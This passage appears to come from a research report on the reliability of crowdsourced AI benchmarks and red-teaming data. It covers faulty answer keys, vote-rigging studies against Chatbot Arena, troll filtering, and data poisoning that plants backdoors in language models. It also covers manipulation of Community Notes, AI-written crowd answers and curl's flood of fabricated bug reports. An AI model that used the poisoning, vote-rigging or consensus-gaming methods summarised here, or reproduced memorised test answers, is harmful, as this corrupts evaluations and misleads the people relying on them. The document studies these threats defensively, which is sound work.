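More people would help under these assumptions. With four options, the right answer can win with less than half the vote, so 34% is enough if the other votes are split evenly among the wrong answers. But a crowd would need roughly a hundred outsiders to get the right answer nine times in ten. At half an hour each, that is about 50 hours of work on one question, which a specialist might answer in an hour or two.

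In practice, even a hundred people may not be enough, because good question writers include a wrong answer that tempts many outsiders at once.

GPQA's hardest subset, Diamond, contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong, so a majority vote of the outsiders would not have confirmed any of the answer keys.

Diamond also shows a safer way to select hard questions. HLE's first filter selected questions only by whether models got them wrong, and a wrong key makes even a correct answer look wrong. Diamond required two experts to reach the official answer on their own, so a wrong key could survive only if both experts made the same mistake as the writer. However, two qualified people have to work through every question, including those the project then discards.

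### Errors in professional work

Paid professionals also produce faulty tests, so it would be unfair to hold open calls to a perfect standard. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A model writes a fix, and a set of tests checks whether it works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by paying experienced software developers to screen tasks from an older collection. Three developers reviewed each task.

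In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark. It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. The Decoder explains that some tests require one particular way of writing the fix, while others check for functions the task doesn't mention. The 59.4% covers only the 138 audited tasks, though The Decoder's article applies it to the whole benchmark. At least 82 tasks were therefore faulty, or about 16% of all 500. Tasks outside the audit may have other flaws, such as tests that accept a broken solution. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

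Errors are concentrated among the hard tasks, which is the same effect as in HLE. As models learned to solve the sound tasks, faulty ones made up a growing share of those still unsolved, even though OpenAI had not selected the original tasks because models failed them.

Leading researchers make mistakes in their own specialities, too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists they knew. Most adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Unlike HLE's organisers, Chandra and colleagues did not reject problems because a model could solve them.

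At first, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, seemed to have got several of these problems wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct in each of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for an equation that matches a curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution depends on some play on the terms of the question.

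Checking only the disagreements could miss errors that the model and the specialist shared. Such errors are unlikely here because most of the answers were numbers that nobody could guess, such as a length to several decimal places. If the model and the specialist reached the same number separately, both were probably right. Their agreement is weaker evidence where the specialist had used AI tools to find the solution, as some had.

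Other physics benchmarks have had similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists regrade leading benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They report broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum.

These error rates do not show whether open calls are better or worse than professional work. OpenAI checked only tasks that models often failed, FutureHouse only two subjects, and Chandra and colleagues only answers that a model disputed. The benchmarks' common weakness is that nobody had solved each item independently before release.

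That kind of check has become much cheaper. Running GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per physics problem. A project could have a strong model answer every question and ask a specialist to recheck any where its answer differs from the key. HLE, by contrast, favoured questions where a model disagreed with the key. The method would be less suitable for tests of a model's own honesty or values, where the model is not an independent judge.

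### What wrong answer keys do to scores

Suppose 18% of a test's answer keys are wrong, the share that experts judged wrong in HLE's biology, chemistry and health set. A model that answers every question correctly would score only 82%, because it gets credit only where the key is right. Readers may conclude that the test is still too hard for it.

Wrong answer keys can also put two strong models in the wrong order. In the table, model A is better at science, with 95% of the sound questions right compared with 90% for model B. On the questions with wrong keys, A gives the wrong answer that the key marks as correct 5% of the time, and B does so 30%.

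| | Credit on 820 sound questions | Credit on 180 questions with wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 820 | 0 | 82.0% |
| Model A | 779 | 9 | 78.8% |
| Model B | 738 | 54 | 79.2% |

Model B scores higher because it repeats more of the test writers' mistakes. It could have learned the same popular misconceptions, or the test and its answers could have leaked into its training data. OpenAI found evidence of such leaks when several leading models reproduced some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes from memory.

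In this example, B needs to match the wrong answer keys about 23 percentage points more often than A to catch up. If A and B answered 98% and 96% of the sound questions correctly, a difference of about 9 points would be enough. The better and more closely matched the models are, the more their ranking depends on the faulty questions.

A score above the ceiling is also a warning sign. If a project knows that about 18% of its answer keys are wrong and a model scores 90%, the model has probably seen the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. If no correct solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum would be 83.6%. This suggests that little room was left for real improvement, although the limit isn't strict, because a correct solution may happen to take the form that a faulty test expects.

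Wrong answer keys do less damage when a researcher compares two versions of one model, since both versions will probably match about the same number of wrong keys. They matter most when someone treats the score as an absolute measure, for example by declaring a model safe because it scores below a threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge. If 18% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer could score only 82%, below a threshold of 85%.

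Some rankings don't use answer keys. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors vote for the better of two replies. But these rankings give dishonest voters more influence.

### Questions that non-specialists can write and check

Most people are specialists in their own language and surroundings. One entry in the Aya dataset asks, in Igbo, how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival. Checking the answer requires knowledge that anyone who grew up with the festival has and a physicist elsewhere lacks. Volunteers can also produce large amounts of text in languages that AI companies tend to neglect. Malagasy had 14,597 entries, the most of any language in the dataset. Aya's contributors also supplied test material, including 250 original prompts in each of seven languages and corrected translations of other prompts in six languages.

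Checking an entry sometimes takes more than speaking the language. In another entry, the question, written in Persian, is how many nests there are in a historic pigeon tower in the city of Meybod, and the answer given is 4,000. Any Persian speaker can judge whether the sentence reads naturally, but most would have to look up the number. A project could ask volunteers to record separately whether the wording is good and whether they know the answer is true, with a source if they looked it up.

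Everyday knowledge works for many tests of behaviour. A test of whether a model goes along with its user's mistakes, like the multiplication item described earlier, can also use the order of the months or the rules of football.

Volunteers can check such items reliably. If each person answers an everyday question correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 99% of the time. Five people answering without seeing the answer key would therefore catch almost every error in it, taking perhaps a minute each. If GPQA's outsiders checked its questions this way, most of the errors they flagged would be false alarms.

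Non-specialists can also check, at least in part, whether a question is clear. About a fifth of the HLE questions that FutureHouse audited had answers that depended on interpretation. Volunteers could restate a question in their own words, and the project could send it back to the writer if two restatements differed in meaning. Volunteers would also notice missing units, a "not" that is easy to overlook, or a question that needs two answers but has only one in its key.

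Readers without training in a subject would miss technical gaps in its test questions. In TheoPhysEval, two physics problems did not fully specify the conventions that the answer depended on. An automated analysis revealed this only after the final runs, and Chandra and colleagues then had to accept more than one answer to those problems.

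## Attack studies: what dishonest contributors can do

Voting and weighting mostly assume that contributors are trying to give the right answer. An open project will also attract people who aren't, for at least four reasons, and each tends to leave a different pattern in the data:

- Careless people answer at random or pick whatever is quickest. Their errors favour no side, and they often contradict themselves when they see an item again.
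- Trolls give bad answers for fun. They might reverse every label or call everything safe. One such answer looks like a slip, but a person's whole record usually gives them away.
- People who want a reward produce whatever the project pays for. Their work tends to be plentiful, repetitive and just good enough to pass, like the templated insults in Anthropic's collection.
- Saboteurs have a stake in the result, perhaps because they work for a company whose model is in the test. They can answer honestly except on the few items that matter to them, so their records may look excellent. The only clue may be that their errors all help the same side.

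Citizen science offers little guidance on sabotage. AI leaderboards offer more, because a high rank can bring a company publicity, funding and customers.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

Chatbot Arena (or LMArena) ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two randomly chosen models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then gives each model a score using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

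probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. A model with a ten-point lead over another is expected to beat it only 51.4% of the time. A fairly small number of false votes can therefore change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that number by adding false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones. They assumed that the attacker could recognise the target model's replies 95% of the time, a rate they had found realistic, and voted only when the target seemed to be one of the pair. Moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts because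 most pairs did not include the target. The lowest-ranked model in the test rose four places with 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a similar set of real votes but had the attacker vote on every pair, which works because the models' scores all depend on each other. With 20,000 false votes, a model rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. In both cases, the attacker always knew which models were which. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the pairs, the gain fell to between four and six places. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the gain averaged three to five places. Even 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

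The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), covers 55 models and about 100,000 votes. With up to 10,000 false votes, models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 rose by more than ten. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that holds for other datasets, the same gain could take up to 100,000 false votes on the site's main leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, but only about 100 on a volunteer project's ranking with 5,000 votes.

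People can also shift the ranking without voting dishonestly. When Fleisig and colleagues added only comparisons in a language that suited the target model, the model rose by up to 15 places. Each of those votes could be sincere, so checking votes individually would not reveal the problem. Giving each language or topic a fixed weight in the final score would limit the effect.

All three studies were simulations on old votes, without the site's full defences. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attack would look much like ordinary voting.

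### What raises the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences, and described the cost of an attack as a sum:

cost = accounts × price per account + prompts × price per prompt + preparation

With no defences, an attacker needs only one account and would spend about $440, nearly all of it on preparation. The site already had bot detection and limits on activity, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated programs). If each account could enter only 100 prompts, an attack that required 206,000 prompts would take 2,060 accounts.

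The researchers estimate that refusing prompts somebody has already used would raise the attacker's costs by about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the same attack. This assumes that the attacker must learn again how the models answer each new prompt. But Min and colleagues could usually recognise models from their answers to new prompts without further training, so the real increase is probably much smaller.

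Both teams also looked for accounts whose votes differed from those of normal users. This caught attackers who voted at random on pairs they didn't care about, but not those who followed the public ranking on such pairs. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but it also misinformed honest readers.

Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept repeating the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. An attacker who mixed in some ordinary votes escaped detection about 80% of the time and kept more than 85% of the gain. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results still left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest votes for a model that had been underrated.

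Huang and colleagues accept that stopping a rich attacker is almost impossible, because the attacker could hire many real people to vote. Defences can only make an attack cost more than the result is worth.

### Separating helpers from trolls

A vote reveals very little about the voter, but written messages reveal more. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how well a program could use such messages to filter out trolls in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They wanted to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. They divided real messages with trusted labels among imaginary contributors, about ten messages each. Half of the contributors were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls.

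They compared several filters:

- The message-level filter trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It removes any message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
- The person-level filter removes everything from a contributor whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
- The combined filter removes the worst contributors, then removes suspicious messages from everyone else.

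The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean data. A perfect filter is one that knows exactly which labels are false.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Message-level | Person-level | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Labelled mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
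| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Called everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Wrote only subtly unsafe messages and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter usually did best. Removing all of a person's labels was too drastic on its own, because most trolls also labelled some messages correctly and the data was needed to train the classifier. When there were no trolls, these filters made the classifier slightly worse by removing honest work.

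The last row is the most worrying for a safety project. All three filters in the table made the result worse, and no method Ju and colleagues tried did better than using the data unchanged. The filters learned from the same contaminated data, which contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle harm. A few expert-labelled examples might have helped, but the researchers did not test this.

They also studied users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public. Crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, including about 13% of all messages that were rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, a score that also used the person's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than a score based on each message alone. These users were unpaid, but they came to chat, not to help with research, so people who sign up for a volunteer project would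 probably behave better.

### Why a few bad submissions can matter

A false vote only shifts a total, but a bad training example can teach a model something that no good example contradicts. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't contain the cue.

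In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data.

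Volunteers are more likely to supply data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. There, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model write gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that companies apply later.

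Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. This may be easy in an open volunteer project. The Aya contributor who misunderstood the format accidentally added almost 15 times as many entries to the dataset as the 250 documents used in this experiment.

Random checks are a poor defence against so few examples. If 250 of OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of them on average, with a 21% chance of containing none. A reviewer would also have to recognise a poisoned message, which might look harmless.

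*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on their own. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model gave 72% of its answers in German when the prompt contained the backdoor's cue, and none when it didn't. In another experiment, clean data raised the share of misaligned answers from about 7% to 16% under the instructions that served as the cue, but made no difference under normal instructions.

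They suggest that the clean examples help the model link the hidden behaviour to the cue rather than to the task. When every example contains both, the model has no basis for separating them. Clean examples provide that basis by pairing the same task with normal behaviour and no cue.

A project that tests each contributor's work by training a model on it separately could approve data that becomes harmful in the full dataset. To catch this, it would need to test the full dataset, and test it again after adding more data. Volunteer projects may be especially exposed because they often give everyone the same template, which produces many closely matching clean examples. But the language models in these experiments were small, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

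Anthropic points out that defenders have one advantage: the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A project can make better use of this advantage if it records who submitted each example, because it can then remove everything from a suspicious contributor and retrain the model.

### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

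A project can also count votes in a way that gives organised groups less power. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, does this in Community Notes. Unpaid users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X replaced its original majority rule on 28 February 2022. The new formula, from *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022), predicts each rating as a sum:

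predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

Nobody has to declare a viewpoint. The program finds the set of values that best fits everyone's ratings. It publishes a note only if the note's helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some other requirements.

Suppose 80 people with a viewpoint of 1 rate a note helpful, and 20 people with a viewpoint of −1 rate it unhelpful. All the raters are of average generosity, and the overall average is 0.17. Giving the note a helpfulness of 0.33 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fits these ratings exactly, since 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden even though 80% of raters found it helpful. If all 100 had rated it helpful, its helpfulness would be 0.83 and its viewpoint 0, and X would publish it.

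This example leaves out a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero to stop X from publishing notes based on too few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the correction has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with a value of zero. Even a note that everyone likes therefore needs roughly nine ratings, because 0.83 × 9 / (9 + 9) is just over 0.40.

Guarding against manipulation slows publication. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that had met the main formula's other requirements, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte's own rule, which publishes a note once its evidence is stronger than the evidence behind earlier published notes, typically saved only 0.9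 hours. Meta publishes about 6% of the notes in its similar program, and has concluded that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

The notes X publishes seem accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be correct. But *Community Notes* (2025) cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement to be published.

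Attackers can also exploit the formula by pretending to disagree with one another. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated coordinated accounts whose past ratings made them look politically diverse. With fewer than ten ratings per note, these accounts could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the publication threshold. The study tested only the core formula, without X's other protections. Four of its researchers work on Community Notes and report that X has since introduced countermeasures.

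Dishonest raters can also suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When 20% of raters coordinated against one side's helpful notes, none of those notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate selectively, as few as 5% could suppress most of the targeted notes.

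X removes raters who disagree too often with its decisions on notes. In the simulation, this filter stopped working once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, because these raters had shifted the decisions so far that their ratings no longer looked unusual.

These percentages amount to far fewer people in a small project than in a large one. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be more than 57,000 people, although an attack on a single note needs far fewer. In a volunteer project with 200 raters, 5% is ten people.

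A bridging rule like this could help a red-teaming project settle politically charged questions of fact. It would be a bad way to decide whether a reply is offensive, because it might discard harms that only one group recognises, such as the stereotypes that most of Adversarial Nibbler's professional raters missed. It also cannot correct a mistake that both sides share.

### What defeats each defence

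| Defence | Works best against | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Random or reversed answers | Honest answers on everything except chosen targets |
| Reputation | Newcomers and repeat offenders | Patience, or enough allies to shift the consensus |
| Identity checks | Cheap duplicate accounts | Bought accounts and recruited people |
| Limits per person | One person flooding the project | Duplicate accounts |
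| Replay of claimed failures | Invented or edited conversations | Silence about real failures, or a judge who accepts trivial ones |

Gold items catch careless people quickly but are poor at catching selective lying. Someone who falsifies one answer in 50 has a 67% chance of getting through 20 gold items without falsifying any, and a single error would look like an honest slip. If the saboteur's targets don't resemble the gold items, even that small risk of detection disappears. Weighting votes by past accuracy can make the problem worse, because it gives the saboteur extra influence.

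Duplicate accounts (several accounts run by one person) weaken most of the other defences. A banned troll can return under a new name, and someone who reaches a daily limit can switch accounts. Identity checks make this harder but may also discourage honest people who want to stay anonymous. Huang and colleagues warn that logins could change how people use Chatbot Arena.

Limiting how much each person can contribute can also exclude useful work, since the most active contributors may be the most useful. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, a limit of 500 attempts per person would have removed about 90% of the attempts by the 50 people who found most of the successful attacks. It makes more sense to limit how many votes one person can cast on other people's work than how many attacks they can submit.

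Assigning items at random is another inexpensive defence for judging tasks. If each item goes to five random raters, a person who controls 5% of the accounts would hold a majority on only about 0.1% of items, and a person who controls 20% would hold one on about 6%. If raters can choose their items, as in Community Notes, three accounts can outvote two honest people on any item. The project would also have to limit skipping, or attackers could skip items until they reached their target.

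Replay is probably the best defence for red-team records because it does not depend on trusting the contributor. The project runs the prompt itself several times and keeps its own copy of the replies. This exposes a faked conversation whether the motive was boredom, money or a grudge against the company. Replay cannot expose a tester who finds a serious failure in their own employer's model and doesn't report it. The only remedy for that is to have enough other people test the same model.

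### Whether volunteers are safer than paid workers

Most of the attacks described here target Chatbot Arena and Community Notes, whose contributors are unpaid. The threat comes from people outside the project who would gain from a false result, so it exists whether or not the project pays its contributors.

Not paying contributors removes the financial incentive to submit padding, such as the AI-written bug reports that flooded the open-source project curl when it offered bounties. Leaderboard places or co-authorship still give contributors some incentive to pad, and trolls submit bad data without being paid.

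Paying people also gives a project some control over them. It can withhold payment for bad work, and platforms such as Mechanical Turk let it select workers with long records of approved tasks. A volunteer project has to build such records itself, and a volunteer who loses an account loses no income. None of these studies compares how often volunteers and paid workers cheat on the same task, so it is unclear which group would be more honest overall.

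The risk of sabotage probably depends on what the project produces. Hardly anyone would gain from mislabelling a randomly chosen feature, and an automatic score would probably expose the false label. A public ranking of companies' models is a much more attractive target. The people best qualified to help with it may work for those companies, so excluding them would deprive the project of a lot of skill. As a reasonable compromise, the project could ask contributors to declare their employer and bar employees from judging their own company's models or its competitors'. It could still accept attacks from anyone, because it can replay them.

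## Surveys and a case history: contributions written with AI

A contributor who lets an AI model do the work may not mean to deceive anyone. Many people now write most things with a model's help, and its answer may be better than their own. But undisclosed AI use is especially damaging in crowdsourced data, because voting works only if people make different mistakes, and people who ask the same model will often make the same ones.

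If three of the five people judging whether a reply is harmful copy the same model's verdict, the majority verdict is always the model's. If 34% of a project's raters copied the model, this would happen on about 22% of items. The usual statistics would not reveal the problem, because copied answers raise agreement, and the Dawid-Skene model would probably rate the copiers as the most accurate people in the project. Researchers also use human ratings to test AI judges. If the raters had secretly used a model similar to the judge, the test would measure only how well the two models agree.

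AI also makes contributions much cheaper to write than to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business program produced 3,560 possible problems for $315, or about 9 cents each. At half an hour per problem, engineers would have needed 1,780 hours to review them, at a cost of $128,000, or about $36 each.

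### What researchers have noticed

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds, mostly through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and 44 of the 100 had seen answers they believed AI had written. The table shows what made those 44 suspicious.

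| Sign | Researchers who mentioned it (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from different workers | 14 |
| Leftover formatting marks | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known AI output | 13 |
| The worker said so | 9 |
| An automatic detector | 5 |

Most of these signs are matters of opinion, and a worker can avoid several of them by asking the model for a plainer style. Fast completion is still useful because it suggests a careless answer whether or not the worker used AI.

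Almost all of the 44 researchers expected some AI use, and 31 took precautions. Of these, 21 warned workers not to use AI, 19 included attention checks, ten disabled copying and pasting, and six added CAPTCHAs. Five of the ten who expected AI use but took no precautions said they were unsure what to do. These figures can't show whether the precautions work, because they leave out researchers who took precautions and then saw no AI-written answers.

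After finding suspicious answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them and 12 kept them with a label. Six kept them without any special treatment, so anyone who reuses those datasets may not know that AI wrote part of them.

The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers. It could be too high, because people who worry about AI use were more likely to respond to the survey, or too low, because many cases probably go unnoticed. Of the researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen AI-written answers, perhaps because they recognise them more easily or have run more studies. Most respondents worked in language technology, so the results may not apply to other fields. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

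Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier estimates of the share of workers who use AI. The 2023 estimate was that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on AI to produce text. In the 2025 estimate, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used it for open-ended questions. The first comes from a task in which workers summarised text, which AI does easily, and the second depends on people admitting that they used AI. Both are also old, given how quickly AI use changes.

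Neither estimate covers volunteers, who have less reason to hurry because they aren't paid per task. But volunteers may still use AI because they lack confidence or want help writing in a second language.

### Detecting copied answers without an answer key

Writing style can't help detect AI use when the answer is a single click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for multiple-choice answers that builds on peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's. The idea is that two people who both examine an item carefully will agree more often than chance, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

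Ordinary peer prediction fails when people copy the same model, because their answers predict each other extremely well. Zhang and colleagues therefore reward only the agreement that the model's answers cannot explain:

1. The researcher asks an AI model all the questions, or a sample of them, and groups the questions by its answer.
2. Within each group, a program works out which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance. For most yes-or-no questions, these are simply two identical answers.
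3. A worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same question.
4. The worker loses a point if their answer to that question agrees with the other person's answer to a different question in the same group.
5. The program averages the result over many comparisons.

Suppose the model labels 100 replies harmless. Two honest raters each consider 20 of them harmful, and 15 of those are the same replies, so the raters agree on 90 of the 100. One rater's answers match the other's answers to different replies 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Each rater's score is the difference, 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22.

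Someone who copies the model calls all 100 replies harmless. Their labels match an honest rater's 80% of the time on the same reply and 80% of the time on different replies, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers always match in both cases, so they also score zero. Without the grouping, two people who copied a model that called half of all replies harmful would match every time on the same reply and half the time on different ones, which would give them 0.5, the maximum score.

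The method can catch every kind of cheating only if the researcher's AI answers account for any link between a cheater's AI answers and either the truth or other cheaters' answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five models, on comments that people had rated for toxicity and pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared, and found that it failed. Even when the researcher and the cheater used the same model, its separate answers were still related after the grouping.

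A weaker assumption is enough to catch people who guess or copy on some or all questions. Within each group, honest people's answers must be more closely related to each other than AI answers are to honest answers or to other AI answers. This generally held when the researcher used the same model as the cheater. It held less reliably when they used different models, and a real project would have to guess which models its contributors use.

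Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always chose the most common answer. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Simple agreement | Dawid-Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | New method |
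|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method clearly helped on the last task but only slightly on the others. Even at 0.85, a cheater outscores a real worker in 15% of pairs, so a project that banned everyone with a low score would lose honest people. A project would do better to treat a low score as a reason to look at someone's work more closely.

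The test was also easier than a real project would be. At most 20% of the workers copied AI, a smaller share than in either earlier estimate, and the researchers used the same model as the copiers. Workers answered an average of about 73 questions in one dataset and 180 in the other. In Gravity Spy, the median volunteer makes two classifications, far too few for a meaningful score.

The method also assumes that people's answers contain information that the model's answers lack. If honest people and the model gave the same correct answers, the honest people would score zero too. The method therefore suits questions of taste or offence better than questions of fact.

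### Reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, installed in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers depend on outsiders to report security flaws, and someone who knows the code has to check each report, much as judges check red-team submissions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures for several years.

From April 2019, curl paid for confirmed flaws through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Rewards started at about $500. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the quality of reports began to fall in late 2024 and collapsed in 2025.

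| Period | Rewards | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About two a week by July | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Some of the 2025 reports were entirely made up. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one that attributed a crash to a function that did not exist and included fake technical evidence of the crash. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it.

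According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), checking each report occupied three or four people, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The team therefore spends 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirms if 5% of reports are real, or 10 to 80 hours if 15% are. The upper figures are probably too high for a typical month, because the team could dismiss the worst reports in minutes.

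Stenberg tried several defences before ending the rewards. A form that asked people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, but then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, which had no reputation to lose.

curl ended its rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In the February 12 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the number of reports had fallen but that AI-written junk was still arriving. curl returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April almost every submission involved AI, but the junk had practically disappeared.

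### Why the reports improved

Money alone doesn't explain how many reports a project gets. The number of reports to curl doubled after it stopped paying rewards. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards, but had seen no meaningful increase while curl was struggling. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from a project that had never paid for reports described a 600% increase. Money may still affect the quality of reports. Stenberg suspected that it was a large part of the problem, and ending the rewards may have driven away people who wanted easy money. The $50 payments at DEF CON 2024 also attracted mass-produced jailbreaks.

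The change of platform might explain the drop in February, since people looking for work on HackerOne would no longer have found curl there. It doesn't explain the improvement well, because the worst reports of 2025 had also come through HackerOne. The interruption could have driven some careless reporters away permanently.

Better AI models are the most likely main cause, since they would explain why both the number and the quality of reports rose while nearly everyone was using AI. When Stenberg asked other projects on social media, people from more than 25, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. The poll was informal, and people with a similar experience were probably more likely to answer, but curl's decisions are unlikely to have caused the trend at Firefox.

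Records from curl alone cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement in report quality. The project dropped its rewards, left HackerOne and returned within about five weeks, while AI tools were improving. A better test would compare many projects over the same months. If reports to projects that kept paying improved as much, ending the rewards probably had little effect on quality, but if those reports stayed poor, the rewards had a larger effect than it now seems.

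### Good reports can also overwhelm a project

Better reports did not solve curl's workload problem. By May 2026, according to *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. The team accepted none in July so that its members could rest, a break announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In October, about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days after it.

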